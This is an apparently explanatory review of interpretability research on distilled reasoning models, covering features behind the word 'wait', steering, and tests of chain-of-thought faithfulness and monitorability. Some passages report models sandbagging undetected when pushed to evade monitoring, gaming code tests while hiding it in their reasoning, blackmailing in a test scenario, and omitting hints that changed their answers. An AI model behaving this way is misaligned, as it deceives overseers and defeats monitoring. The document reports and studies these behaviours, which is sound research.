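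The estimate assumes that the rate stays the same as the feature shrinks to zero. This fails when the model is already almost certain to write "wait". If either of two features is enough to bring the probability to 99%, the gradient is close to zero and both features get low scores. The method could also easily miss features that stop the model from writing "wait" in other texts, because a "wait" followed in every text used.

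Troitskii and colleagues averaged each feature's scores and studied the 50 features with the highest averages and the 50 with the lowest. They chose these numbers to keep the lists short, and they don't report how many other features noticeably raise or lower the probability of "Wait".

The top 50 features are mostly active at "wait" and "But", in passages where the model backtracks or checks itself. The bottom 50 are more varied, and many are active where the model starts again or concludes. For example, feature 1565 is active at the full stop that ends the reasoning, and feature 32252 at the final answer to a math problem.

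Many features in each list also exist in the base model. More of the bottom features than the top ones seem to exist only in the distilled model, which suggests that distillation taught it when not to write "wait" as well as when to write it. But the crosscoder used the sparsity penalty that can make shared features look new, and the researchers advise caution about this classification.

### Steering just before "wait"

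To see what the 100 features do, the researchers steered the student on one problem, finding three prime numbers that add up to 100. Steering began at the token before the first "wait" and continued for up to 200 tokens. They tried ten strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 for each feature, which gave 1,000 continuations.

Without steering, the student writes "Wait" and checks whether there is a solution that doesn't use 2. It correctly decides that there isn't, because three odd numbers have an odd sum. Steering with four of the features produced other patterns:

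| Pattern | What the steered student wrote |
|---|---|
| Restarting | It proposed going back to the beginning and trying another approach |
| Recalling knowledge | It brought up unrelated questions and news about the US government |
| Expressing uncertainty | It repeated "I don't know" many times |
| Concluding or double-checking | It wrapped up when steered one way, and looked for another possibility when steered the other way |

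These labels may overstate what the features do. The researchers scaled the steering vector to the length of the activation, so at a strength of 1.5 the added vector is 1.5 times as long as the activation. If the two are at right angles, the steering vector accounts for 69% of the squared length of their sum. A model that repeats "I don't know" after such a large change may be malfunctioning rather than uncertain.

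The steered text also doesn't always match the scores. Three of the four features are in the bottom 50, so they should make "wait" less likely. But at a strength of 1.25, steering with at least two of these three produced continuations that began with "Wait". The score estimates the effect of removing a feature at its natural strength, which is a poor guide to the effect of adding far more of it.

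Strong steering with top features often made the model repeat "wait" endlessly, and steering in the opposite direction made the word disappear. Troitskii and colleagues' best guess is that these features simply help produce the word, but they could not tell whether the features also trigger a particular kind of reasoning.

They then tested the four features on 100 MATH-500 problems whose unsteered answers contained "wait". They steered only the first 100 tokens, because steering throughout damaged the text.

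| Feature steered | List | Correct answers out of 100 | Median increase in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 81 | |
| 188 | Bottom 50 | 84 | 28% |
| 744 | Bottom 50 | 81 | 39% |
| 25929 | Bottom 50 | 79 | 21% |
| 31748 | Top 50 | 61 | 45% |

Steering with each of the four features made the answers longer, including the three that should make "wait" less likely. The student may have used the extra tokens to recover after steering disturbed the start of its answer, and the same disturbance could explain the loss of 20 correct answers with feature 31748. Steering with random vectors of equal norm would show how much of each effect is specific to the feature.

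### Transcoder adapters

A crosscoder describes the activations at one layer, so it can't show what made a feature active. Hu and colleagues instead modelled the computation that fine-tuning changed. They compared the 7B student with its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using a sparse network at each of the 28 layers that they call a transcoder adapter. An ordinary SAE rebuilds an activation, while a transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts its output. The adapter T has to predict only the difference between the two models' MLPs:

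T(x) = W_dec ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

MLP_base(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_student(x)

The researchers replaced the student's MLPs with those of the base model, added the adapters, and kept the student's attention and embeddings (the vectors that first represent each token). They trained only the adapters. Each adapter has 8,192 features, for a total of about 229,000.

The training text was 50,000 solutions by QwQ-32B. The loss trains the adapters to match the student's next-token probabilities and its activations at every layer, and it penalizes active features to keep them sparse. Another term penalizes changes in the predictions when one model's activations are fed into the remaining layers of the other. This makes it harder for the adapters to reach the right output through computations that the student doesn't use.

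To check the result, the researchers measured how often each model's most probable next token differed from the student's. L0 here is averaged over layers as well as tokens.

| Model | Most probable token differs from the student's |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Student with the base model's MLPs, no adapters | 28.5% |
| The same, with the sparsest adapters (L0 of 0.1) | 13.6% |
| The same, with the densest adapters (L0 of about 10) | 9.2% |
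| The same, with MLPs fine-tuned to imitate the student | 8.5% |

The last row is a realistic limit because the student was trained on text from R1, while the adapters were trained on text from QwQ-32B. With only ten active features per layer, the adapters come close to that limit. On four mathematics and science benchmarks, they also matched the length of the student's answers and typically recovered 50–90% of the accuracy gained through fine-tuning.

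The model without adapters has the student's attention but not its MLPs. It wrote short answers and almost never hesitated, so the changes to attention and embeddings are not enough by themselves to produce the student's style. It also fell into repetition in 32% of its answers, compared with 0.2% for the student and 8% for the version with adapters (L0 of 1.4) that Hu and colleagues used for the rest of their study. The mixture of parts may therefore have damaged this model.

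### The features that fine-tuning added

Hu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini classify 7,000 adapter features based on the passages that activate them most strongly and the tokens they promote. About 48% concerned general language, such as punctuation and common words, 37% concerned technical content in mathematics, science or code, and 8.6% concerned behaviour typical of reasoning models. This last group includes features that promote words like "Wait", features that respond to particular phrases, and a few that respond to a stage of the reasoning, such as returning to an assumption.

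The researchers suggest that reasoning training may add more domain knowledge than reasoning-specific mechanisms, but the classification is weak evidence for this. They instructed GPT-5-mini to reserve the reasoning class for the hesitant, self-commenting style of these models, and to count "therefore" as language and "let x be" as mathematics. A feature that helps the student choose the next step in a proof would probably be classed as technical. The passages also came from a technical dataset of mathematics, code and science.

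A small minority of the adapter features controlled more than half the length of the student's answers, so the number of features is also a poor guide to their importance.

### Tracing one "Wait"

The researchers found these features by studying an AIME 2025 problem that asks for the sum of all bases b above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base b these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must divide 56. Because b is above 9, b + 7 can only be 28 or 56, so the bases are 21 and 49, and their sum is 70.

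After about 1,100 tokens, the model with adapters reached this answer and stated it. Its most probable next token was "Wait".

To find out why, Hu and colleagues built an attribution graph, a diagram that estimates how much each part of a computation contributed to one output. The nodes are the tokens of the text, the active adapter features and the score for "Wait". Each edge gives the estimated contribution of one node to another. The rest of the network only carries contributions between nodes.

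The largest contributions to "Wait" came from **hesitation output features**, whose directions promote words like "wait". These features depended on very few other adapter features. Some of their input came from **template features**, which are active only at formatting tokens in the prompt, such as the marker that opens the user's turn. The rest came directly from the text's tokens, through computation the adapters don't describe. Hu and colleagues see this as support for Ward and colleagues' finding that distillation reuses representations from the base model. Earlier hesitation words in the text also contributed directly to "Wait", which fits language models' general tendency to repeat patterns.

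The token "70" did not contribute meaningfully, and the graph had no adapter features for checking a result or expressing uncertainty. The researchers found similar graphs for a "Wait" in the middle of a solution and for one where the model seemed confused by a typo in the prompt.

This suggests that the student writes "Wait" rather mechanically: the prompt's format marks the text as a chain of thought, and features that promote hesitation then make "Wait" likely at certain places, whatever conclusion comes before it. An attribution graph explains only a single token, so the researchers had to test this account on whole answers.

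### Removing and adding the features

The first step was to select the two groups of features by fixed rules. A hesitation output feature has "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively" among the ten tokens it promotes most, and 4,812 features met this condition. A template feature has at least 80% of its top passages at the same formatting position, and 811 qualified. Together the groups contain 5,623 features, or 2.4% of the total.

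The researchers then removed these features from the full set of adapters, or started without adapters and added only these features.

| Adapter features present | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| All | 5.5 |
| All except hesitation output features | 1.5 |
| All except both groups | 0.5 |
| None | Almost 0 |
| Template features only | 0.2 |
| Hesitation output features only | 1.5 |
| Both groups only | 8.2 |

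Removing both groups also cut the average answer from 7,800 tokens to 3,500. Changing as many as 50,000 random features had smaller effects.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the first result is unsurprising, because they chose features that promote hesitation words. The additions are more informative, because adding both groups together had a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. This supports the link between them in the graph. But the model that received them already had the student's attention, so the features are sufficient only in combination with it.

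Without the two groups, the model was as accurate as before on MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and AMC 2023, a mathematics competition easier than AIME. On AMC 2023 its answers shrank from 7,200 to 3,200 tokens. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the four for this model, accuracy fell from 26% to 20%.

That fall may be real. The researchers ran each of the 30 problems ten times, so it represents about 18 of 300 attempts, a little under two standard errors assuming the attempts are independent. Checking would plausibly matter most on problems where the first attempt often fails. Many of the tokens deleted on easier problems were probably unnecessary.

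Suppressing the same features in the student itself also shortened its answers and slightly reduced its accuracy. This intervention was cruder, because subtracting the features at full strength made the output incoherent and the researchers used half strength instead. Galichin and colleagues' ban on ten expressions lowered the 8B student's AIME accuracy far more, but it also covered expressions that don't signal hesitation.

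### Evidence for a habit

Models can become much better at mathematics without starting to write "wait", which supports the view that hesitation is largely a matter of style. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, compared models before and after various kinds of training. In 18 cases, reinforcement learning was applied directly to a base model that hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, but 17 of the 18 trained models still wrote "wait" less than once in 20,000 tokens.

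By contrast, 13 of 14 models trained on written chains of thought began to use "wait", although their base models had not. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B writes it 4.8 times per 1,000 tokens. The exception, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, tends to open sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead, so the word a model uses may depend on the text it was trained on.

Reasoning models also recheck their work when there is little need. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) found that a classifier can predict from a model's activations whether an answer is correct, and that models still recheck correct answers that the classifier rates highly. *Oops, Wait* describes a similar pattern in the 32B Qwen student, where the probability of the right answer tends to jump at one point in the chain of thought and some uses of "wait" come after the jump. The "Wait" after 70 looks like one of these.

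### What the graph could miss

An error detector should be inactive after a correct answer, so its absence from the graph for 70 doesn't show that the student lacks one. The similar graph for the typing error is better evidence, because there was an error to detect. A "Wait" that follows a wrong sum would be more relevant, because the mistake would be in the student's own calculation.

Kou and colleagues tested how mistakes affect the use of "wait" in OLMo-3, a family of models whose developers published every stage of training. They gave the models partial solutions, some correct and others with one arithmetic error, and recorded whether the models wrote "wait" within two sentences.

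| Model | After an error | After correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B base model | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| The same model after reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% |

The base model had learned to write "wait" during a training stage that included written chains of thought, much as the distilled models did. It still wrote the word more than twice as often after an error as after correct steps, so a word learned by imitation can carry information about mistakes.

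Many uses of "wait" could still be pointless. Suppose one step in ten contains an error (an invented rate). With the base model's percentages, incorrect steps followed by "wait" would make up 0.1 × 0.471 = 0.047 of all steps, and correct steps followed by "wait" would make up 0.9 × 0.199 = 0.179. Only about 21% of the steps followed by "wait" would then contain an error. If the 7B student behaves similarly, a randomly chosen "Wait" will usually follow a correct step, even though the model writes the word more often after errors.

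For the distilled models, the main evidence is the correlation that *Oops, Wait* reports between "wait" and wrong answers. In the 32B student, the probability of "Wait" at the start of a new paragraph averaged 25.8% in wrong answers and 15.4% in correct ones. Harder problems could lead to both more uses of "Wait" and more wrong answers, even if the model doesn't detect any errors.

If the 7B student does detect errors, it could do so in parts of the network that the adapters don't describe. For instance, an MLP that distillation left unchanged might compare two results. The graph would then show only contributions from the tokens involved, with no feature labelled "verification". The missing contribution from "70" is evidence against a check of the final sum, but not against a check that depends on earlier steps.

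Attention is the larger gap, because distillation changed it and the adapters omit it. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied a model trained to combine given numbers into a target number. Disabling as few as three attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, was enough to stop the model from verifying its answers. They also found similar components in the base model and in a general DeepSeek-R1 model. The task was narrow and its format very regular, but the result shows that verification can depend on attention, which Hu and colleagues' method treats only as a channel between nodes.

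There is also some evidence of an error signal in the 7B student itself. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on the student's activations at the end of each answer. The classifier rated a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random correct one 85% of the time. But when they compared answers to the same problem, it rated the correct ones as more suspect, though the difference was not significant and they had only 14 usable problems. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise hard problems rather than mistakes.

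*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) proposes that reasoning models have learned to use an existing error signal to trigger backtracking. This would reconcile the two views, because distillation would have connected a real judgement to a stock phrase. It is still a hypothesis, but one could test it on the 7B student by continuing two copies of the same solution, one ending in the correct sum, 70, and the other in a wrong sum, and comparing how active the hesitation output features are. If they were equally active, the habit account would be much stronger. If they were more active after the wrong sum, the next step would be finding which attention heads carry the difference.

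The closest existing experiment on DeepSeek's smaller R1 models is in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, where Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted an arithmetic error at the start of the chain of thought in models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. On grade-school problems, the models explicitly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases. In 55–78% of cases, the chain of thought ended with a wrong result but the final answer after it was right.

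Phan and colleagues attribute this to a hidden ability to detect errors. They subtracted the average activations of normal final answers from those of answers that had recovered from an error. In the 32B model, the resulting direction promotes "Wait" more than any other token. But the direction comes from the final answer, where the model contradicts its own chain of thought, so it could represent that contradiction rather than the detection of the original error. These models also often recovered from a mistake without writing a correction, and the adapter version of the 7B student wrote "Wait" after a correct answer.

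## What it means for a chain of thought to be faithful

If the 7B student generates "Wait" after a correct answer merely as a learned pattern, a reader who takes the word as a sign of doubt is wrong about how the model works.

A chain of thought is faithful to the degree that it states what determined the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, cite a similar definition by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who described faithfulness as the alignment between an explanation and the model's true reasoning process. To find out what determined an answer, researchers usually change something, such as a phrase in the question or a sentence in the chain, and see whether the answer changes. A chain can be unfaithful by omitting something that affected the answer or by citing a reason that didn't. Faithfulness comes in degrees because the same chain can contain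 both real and invented steps.

### Correctness, plausibility and monitorability

A chain of thought is correct if its steps and answer are right, whatever produced them. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models, including an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B.

| | Chain labelled faithful | Chain labelled unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
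| Correct answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

By these labels, 23% of the correct answers came with an unfaithful chain, and 48% of the wrong answers came with a faithful one. But Shen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe the internal reasoning, so the experts had only the text and looked for visible signs such as skipped steps. They could pass a chain that was invented but well written, or fail one that explained a real calculation badly. The labels therefore partly measure plausibility, which is how convincing a chain is to its reader.

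Making a chain of thought more plausible can make it less faithful. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) collected pairs of responses in which a hint had led the model to the same answer, but only one response acknowledged the hint. GPT-4o rated how well each response followed the user's instructions, and it usually gave the higher rating to the one that didn't mention the hint.

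A chain of thought is monitorable if a reader can learn from it what they need to know, usually whether the model is misbehaving. OpenAI measures monitorability by how much incriminating information the chain contains, according to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is easy to monitor even if the arithmetic in the same chain is made up.

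OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that monitorability fell between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text, but concludes that developers also need auditing methods that don't depend on the chain of thought. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says that Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes a token through the same layers repeatedly, and that several safety experts fear other companies will extend the technique until people can no longer follow a model's reasoning.

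Interpretability researchers also call an SAE or a transcoder adapter "faithful" when it reproduces the original model well. This is unrelated to whether the model's chain of thought is faithful, because adapters that reproduced the 7B student perfectly would also reproduce every invented step in its reasoning.

### Three difficult cases

In the earlier problem of pricing 12 pens sold in packs of three for 2 dollars, suppose the prompt also contains an answer key with the number 8. The model copies the 8 but writes "12 pens make 4 packs, and 4 × 2 = 8." Every step is correct, but the chain is unfaithful because the answer came from the key. Shen and colleagues call this post-hoc reasoning. The same text would be faithful if the model had done the multiplication, so the text alone can't show whether the chain is faithful. If the model used both the key and the calculation, removing either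 one might leave the answer unchanged, so a test that removes only one at a time could miss both causes.

In another run, the model writes "4 × 2 = 6" and then answers 8. The written step can't have produced that answer, and whatever did is missing from the text, so the chain is unfaithful even though the answer is right. Phan and colleagues often saw this pattern in DeepSeek's smaller R1 models after inserting an arithmetic error. The chain misstates the step whether the model recalculated silently or had the right product all along and wrote the wrong number.

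A check that doesn't change the answer is harder to judge. Suppose the model reaches 8 and continues, "Wait, let me check. Four packs at 2 dollars each is 8. Yes." A real check also leaves a right answer unchanged, so the lack of an effect doesn't make the sentence unfaithful. The check was real if the model would have reconsidered its answer had the recalculation given 6. If it would have answered 8 anyway, the check played no part in the answer and would mislead a reader who trusted the answer because of it.

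### The hint test

The most common test of faithfulness adds an influence to the prompt and looks for it in the chain of thought. Chua and Evans did this with multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, a collection covering many subjects:

1. Ask the model a question, let it reason, and record its answer, say A.
2. Ask again with a hint, such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is B."
3. Keep the question only if the answer changes from A to B.
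4. Have a second language model judge whether the new chain acknowledges that the hint changed the answer. Merely repeating the hint doesn't count.

The result is the share of changed answers for which the chain acknowledges the hint. Some answers would change even without the hint, because models are sensitive to small differences in a prompt. R1 changed 18.7% of its answers to match the professor's, and 1.3% when the added phrase was only "Please answer this question:". So perhaps one in 14 of the changes attributed to the professor had another cause.

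R1 acknowledged the professor in 59% of the changed answers, while DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model, did so in 7%. R1 acknowledged other hints less often. In one, a black square marked the right option in several example questions and then a wrong option in the real question. R1 acknowledged following the squares 25% of the time. When the user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", R1 never gave that as its reason for changing its answer.

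Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a larger version with 12 open-weight reasoning models, 498 questions and six kinds of hint, including a supposed expert's opinion, an answer key in the prompt's metadata and a claim that the model had given this answer before. The models include R1 but none of those distilled from it. Young also reports that Chen and colleagues (2025), who introduced these six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, found that R1 acknowledged them 39% of the time. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, give a rate for a distilled model on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

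| Source | Model | Hint | Changed answers with the hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, as Young reports | R1 | Six kinds | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | R1 | Professor | 59% |
| Chua and Evans | R1 | Black squares | 25% |
| Young, Claude as judge | R1 | Five kinds | 75% |
| Young, keywords and then a panel of judges | R1 | Mixed | 95% |
| Chua and Evans | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Professor | 48% |
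| Chua and Evans | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Black squares | 9% |
| Jia and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Hints on GPQA | 54% |

R1's overall faithfulness rate ranges from 39% to 95%, so no single figure should be treated as R1's faithfulness. Young used more explicit hints than Chen and colleagues, and the version of R1 may also have differed. The rate also depends heavily on how the chains are judged. Across the 12 models, when the hint was an expert's opinion, the keyword method counted 97% of the chains as faithful, while Claude counted 54%. A chain can contain "the professor believes" without saying that the professor's opinion changed the answer.

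Distillation seems to transfer some of R1's tendency to discuss hints. The distilled Llama-70B model acknowledged the professor hint 48% of the time, compared with 8% for the original chat model. It acknowledged the black-squares hint much less often, which suggests that it didn't acquire a general ability to report what influences it. Chua and Evans found that smaller distilled models tended to acknowledge hints less often, so the 8B model's rates are probably lower than the 70B model's.

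### What an unmentioned hint leaves open

A chain that acknowledges the hint can still be unfaithful. The model might mention the professor and then invent an argument for the professor's answer. The test also detects only the influence that the experimenter planted, so it misses any others that the chain leaves out.

A chain of thought can also credit a hint that didn't change the answer. Of the chains in which R1 acknowledged the professor's influence, only 63% came with a changed answer. In the rest, R1 would apparently have given the same answer without the hint. Some of these acknowledgments may still be accurate, since a professor's agreement can add support for an answer the model already favoured.

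Zaman and Srivastava argue that the test doesn't distinguish unfaithfulness from incompleteness, because a short text can't contain everything that influenced a large network. They ran it on three small chat models and found that in at least 80% of the cases where the hint changed the answer, the chain didn't mention the hint. Replacing the entire chain in these cases with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. So the chain often contributed to the answer even when it didn't mention the hint.

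They also sampled 128 answers per question to see whether the models would mention the hint on other attempts. If n of the samples follow the hint and c of those mention it, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen samples mentions it is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For Gemma-3-4B with the professor hint, this reached about 90% at k = 16. For the other two models it stayed below 50%, and with black squares or metadata it hardly rose with k for any of the models.

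Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise as a sign that the chains are incomplete, but it gives little reason to trust any particular chain. If each sample had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 samples would mention it about 89% of the time. Any single chain would still omit it 87% of the time. The result shows that the model can mention the professor, but the chain it wrote still omits the reason its answer changed.

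### Whether the answer needs the chain

Jia and colleagues define faithfulness without reference to any particular hint. Information can travel from the prompt P to the answer A through the chain of thought C, or it can bypass the chain. They ask for three properties:

- **Sufficiency.** The chain contains enough information to determine the answer.
- **Completeness.** Once the chain is known, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer.
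- **Necessity.** Changing the chain changes the answer.

To measure sufficiency, they give the chain to an outside model q and compute the entropy of its prediction:

H_q(A | C) = −Σ_a q(a | C) log q(a | C)

Lower entropy means a more sufficient chain. For the other two properties, they block the attention from the answer's tokens to either the prompt or the chain and measure how much the model's own prediction p changes:

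completeness: D_KL(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C)), where lower is better

necessity: D_KL(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P)), where higher is better

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_a p(a) log(p(a)/r(a)), which is 0 when the distributions p and r are identical. Suppose a hinted model gives B a probability of 0.9 and A a probability of 0.1. Blocking the prompt lowers B to 0.2, because the chain supports A. The first divergence is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. If blocking the chain leaves B at 0.9, the second divergence is 0, which means the answer came from the prompt and the chain did not affect it.

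If the hint had led the model to write an argument for B, blocking the prompt might leave B's probability at 0.9. A chain that never mentioned the hint would then count as complete, because blocking the prompt tests only whether the chain carries the hint's effect. The same chain would be unfaithful under the hint test, which checks whether it names the hint as the cause.

Jia and colleagues also measure how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each token's embedding. They add up these sensitivities over the chain and divide by the total for the prompt, chain and answer. They treat a high share for the chain as evidence that the chain is necessary, and a high share for the prompt as evidence of a shortcut.

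To validate the measures, they compared R1-Distill-Qwen-14B with Qwen3-8B on GPQA questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89% of its chains, compared with 54% for the distilled model. Qwen3-8B also scored better on the entropy and sensitivity measures, but worse on the divergence for necessity, since removing the chain changed its predictions less. This is a weak validation because a measure unrelated to faithfulness would rank two models correctly half the time.

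The measures have other weaknesses:

- Entropy shows how certain the outside model is, even if it is certain of the wrong answer. In the pen run with the silent correction, the chain points clearly to 6, so it could count as sufficient although the model answered 8.
- Blocking attention to the prompt doesn't remove all of the prompt's influence. The activations at the chain's tokens already contain information from the prompt, so a hint can reach the answer through them without appearing in the words.
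- The sensitivity shares depend on length. If every token mattered equally and the prompt had 200 tokens, a chain of 800 tokens would get 80% of the combined share and a chain of 3,800 would get 95%.
- A model may be able to answer an easy question without a chain and still use the chain when it has one. Blocking the chain would then make it look unnecessary.

The account has had more practical success in training. Jia and colleagues trained Gemma models to repair code, rewarding them for passing visible tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the models often wrote a table of the expected outputs instead of fixing the code, and almost never mentioned this in their chains. When only the chain's tokens could contribute directly to the weight updates, the models still cheated but wrote about it much more often, which improved monitorability. The researchers designed the method for reinforcement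 learning and haven't shown that it would work on students trained by imitation.

### Resampling single sentences

Measures for a whole chain can't tell which of its sentences mattered, so they would overlook a useless check in an otherwise necessary chain. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, test one sentence at a time. They keep the text before the sentence, let the model continue from there 100 times, and select the runs in which the new sentence has a different meaning. Then they compare the final answers with those from runs that kept the original sentence:

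importance = D_KL(answers without the sentence ‖ answers with it)

If the model answers 8 in 90% of the runs that include a sentence and in 60% of the runs that omit it, and gives the same other answer in all the remaining runs, the sentence's importance is about 0.31.

A model may also write the removed idea again a few sentences later. If "12 pens make 4 packs" disappears from the second sentence and returns in the fourth, the answer will stay the same and the second sentence will seem unimportant. Macar and colleagues therefore resample each reappearance until the idea no longer returns, and count the attempts. A second version of the importance score uses only runs in which the idea never returns.

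One test of this method used a scenario in which reasoning models, including a version of R1, blackmail someone. The models' chains contained sentences about self-preservation, which seem to explain the blackmail. But these sentences disappeared after one to four attempts to remove them, and their importance was only 0.001–0.003, comparable to moving a 50% chance to about 53%. Sentences that planned the blackmail mattered more. The stated motive therefore probably did not drive the decision, at least not through those sentences.

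The method of replacing a sentence also matters. Handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail. Experiments that insert "Wait" into a student's chain by hand may therefore underestimate the word's effect. Sampling until the model writes it would be a better test.

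The experiment closest to the 8B student used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Macar and colleagues selected 40 questions on which a hint made a wrong answer at least ten percentage points more likely, and for each question picked a chain that followed the hint without mentioning it. They cut the chain after each sentence in turn, removed the hint from the question, and had the model finish each partial chain 100 times. The model gave the hinted answer more often as the partial chain got longer, and the increase was usually gradual.

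Part of the hint's effect remained when these chains were placed in a prompt without the hint, so the chains influenced the answer rather than only justifying one the hint had already fixed. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning, in which the hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to backtrack. "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint, so the hint may work partly by making the model less likely to reconsider.

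The gradual increase is weaker evidence that the hint acts throughout the chain, because any chain that argues for B should make B more likely as more of the chain is included, whether or not a hint led to it. Comparing these chains with unhinted ones that reached the same wrong answer would show how much of the increase is specific to hints.

Resampling alone also can't show whether a check was real. Removing "Wait, let me check" from the correct pen solution should leave the answer at 8 whether or not the check was real. An experimenter would have to start from a solution containing a mistake and see whether removing the check makes the wrong answer more common. Even then, the test would show only how the written sentence affects the text that follows. It can't identify a cause that the model never writes down, so some researchers look for one in the activations.

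## Whether features can show that a chain of thought is faithful

To use features to show that a chain of thought is faithful, a researcher would have to find the features that determined the answer, work out what they represent, and check that the same reasons appear in the text. This argument has five premises.

| Premise | What the evidence allows for the 8B student |
|---|---|
| The feature's label is right. | A label is a hypothesis, and none of the 40 candidates that Ma and colleagues tested with counterexamples passed as a reasoning feature. |
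| The SAE captures the relevant part of the activation. | This is doubtful, because the main SAE leaves part of the variance unexplained and SAEs tend to miss rare directions. |
| The feature affects the answer and not only the wording. | Steering clearly changes the wording, but the evidence for an effect on correctness is weak. |
| Its effect can be followed through thousands of written tokens. | Attribution graphs explain one token at a time, and every written token changes the input for the next. |
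| What it represents can be compared with what the text says. | A rough comparison is possible, but a label of a few words rarely matches or contradicts a particular sentence. |

A researcher could show that a chain of thought is unfaithful by finding one feature that changed the answer and that the text leaves out. Showing that a chain is faithful is harder, because the researcher has to rule out any important cause the text doesn't mention, including causes that the SAE has no feature for.

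### Answering with and without the chain

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, tested whether a model uses the same features when it answers directly as when it answers after a chain of thought. They studied Llama-3.1-8B (the student's base model), two Gemma-2 models and two Qwen3 models, with ready-made SAEs. The questions came from GSM8K, from two sets of school science questions (OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy) and from LogiQA, a set of logic questions. For each question and layer, the method has these steps:

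1. Ask for the answer directly and record the activation r at the answer position.
2. Have the model write a chain of thought, then record the activation at the answer position after it.
3. Encode both activations with the same SAE. The shared features, S, are those active in both.
4. Ablate all the shared features, which changes r to r', and measure how far the probability of the answer ŷ falls.

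Δp = P(ŷ | r) − P(ŷ | r')

If the model gives its direct answer a probability of 0.8, and removing the shared features lowers it to 0.3, Δp is 0.5. The researchers interpret a large Δp as evidence of faithfulness.

They also measured how well the two runs matched, mainly by the cosine similarity between their feature strengths. The match was usually close, but it hardly predicted the causal effect. Among answers with an above-median match, 54% had an above-median Δp, compared with 50% expected by chance. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figure was 51–55%, depending on the dataset. Two runs can therefore have very similar features even if those features don't matter much to the answer.

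This table gives the average Δp for two of the models. The control removes randomly chosen features that were active only in the direct run.

| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B, shared | Llama-3.1-8B, control | Qwen3-8B, shared | Qwen3-8B, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 0.145 | 0.068 | 0.642 | 0.172 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.275 | 0.147 | 0.798 | 0.170 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.371 | 0.195 | 0.924 | 0.178 |
| GSM8K | 0.037 | 0.022 | 0.169 | 0.096 |

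The paper describes the control effects as close to zero, but in Llama-3.1-8B they are about half as large as the effects of the shared features. The control also removed fewer features than it should have on LogiQA, because Llama-3.1-8B had an average of 13.4 shared features but only 4.2 that were active in the direct run alone. The evidence that the shared features are special is much stronger for Qwen3-8B, although its control has the same problem on LogiQA.

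Even in Qwen3-8B, the shared features may matter because they are strong, not because the chain also uses them. Removing the same number of the strongest features from the direct run had nearly the same effect (0.678 on LogiQA), and strong features are more likely to be active in both runs. Some of the shared features also seem to relate to the format of the questions. When the researchers left in place the features shared on more than 90% of the LogiQA questions, removing the rest had only 30% of the original effect in Llama-3.1-8B.

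A larger problem is that a chain can score well on this test and still be unfaithful. If the prompt for the pen problem includes an answer key, and the model copies the 8 from it with or without a chain, both runs will probably share the features involved in copying. Removing those features lowers the probability of 8, so Δp is high even though the model didn't use the multiplication in the chain to get the answer. Wang and colleagues say they measure the reuse of causally important features and don't claim to settle what faithfulness is.

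The test also leaves out the chains that matter most for a distilled reasoning model, because the researchers kept only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without the chain. On a hard competition problem, the model may well need thousands of tokens to reach its answer, and its answer without the chain would then usually differ.

Unlike these measurements, the paper's case studies of four questions with Gemma-2-9B compare features with sentences. Gemini 3 Flash described the shared features based on the passages that activate them most, and the researchers picked some whose descriptions fitted the topic. For a question about Chinese folk art, the features at layer 11 included one for Chinese names in Latin script and one for names and the formatting of test questions. Removing all the shared features at that layer lowered the probability of the answer by 0.67.

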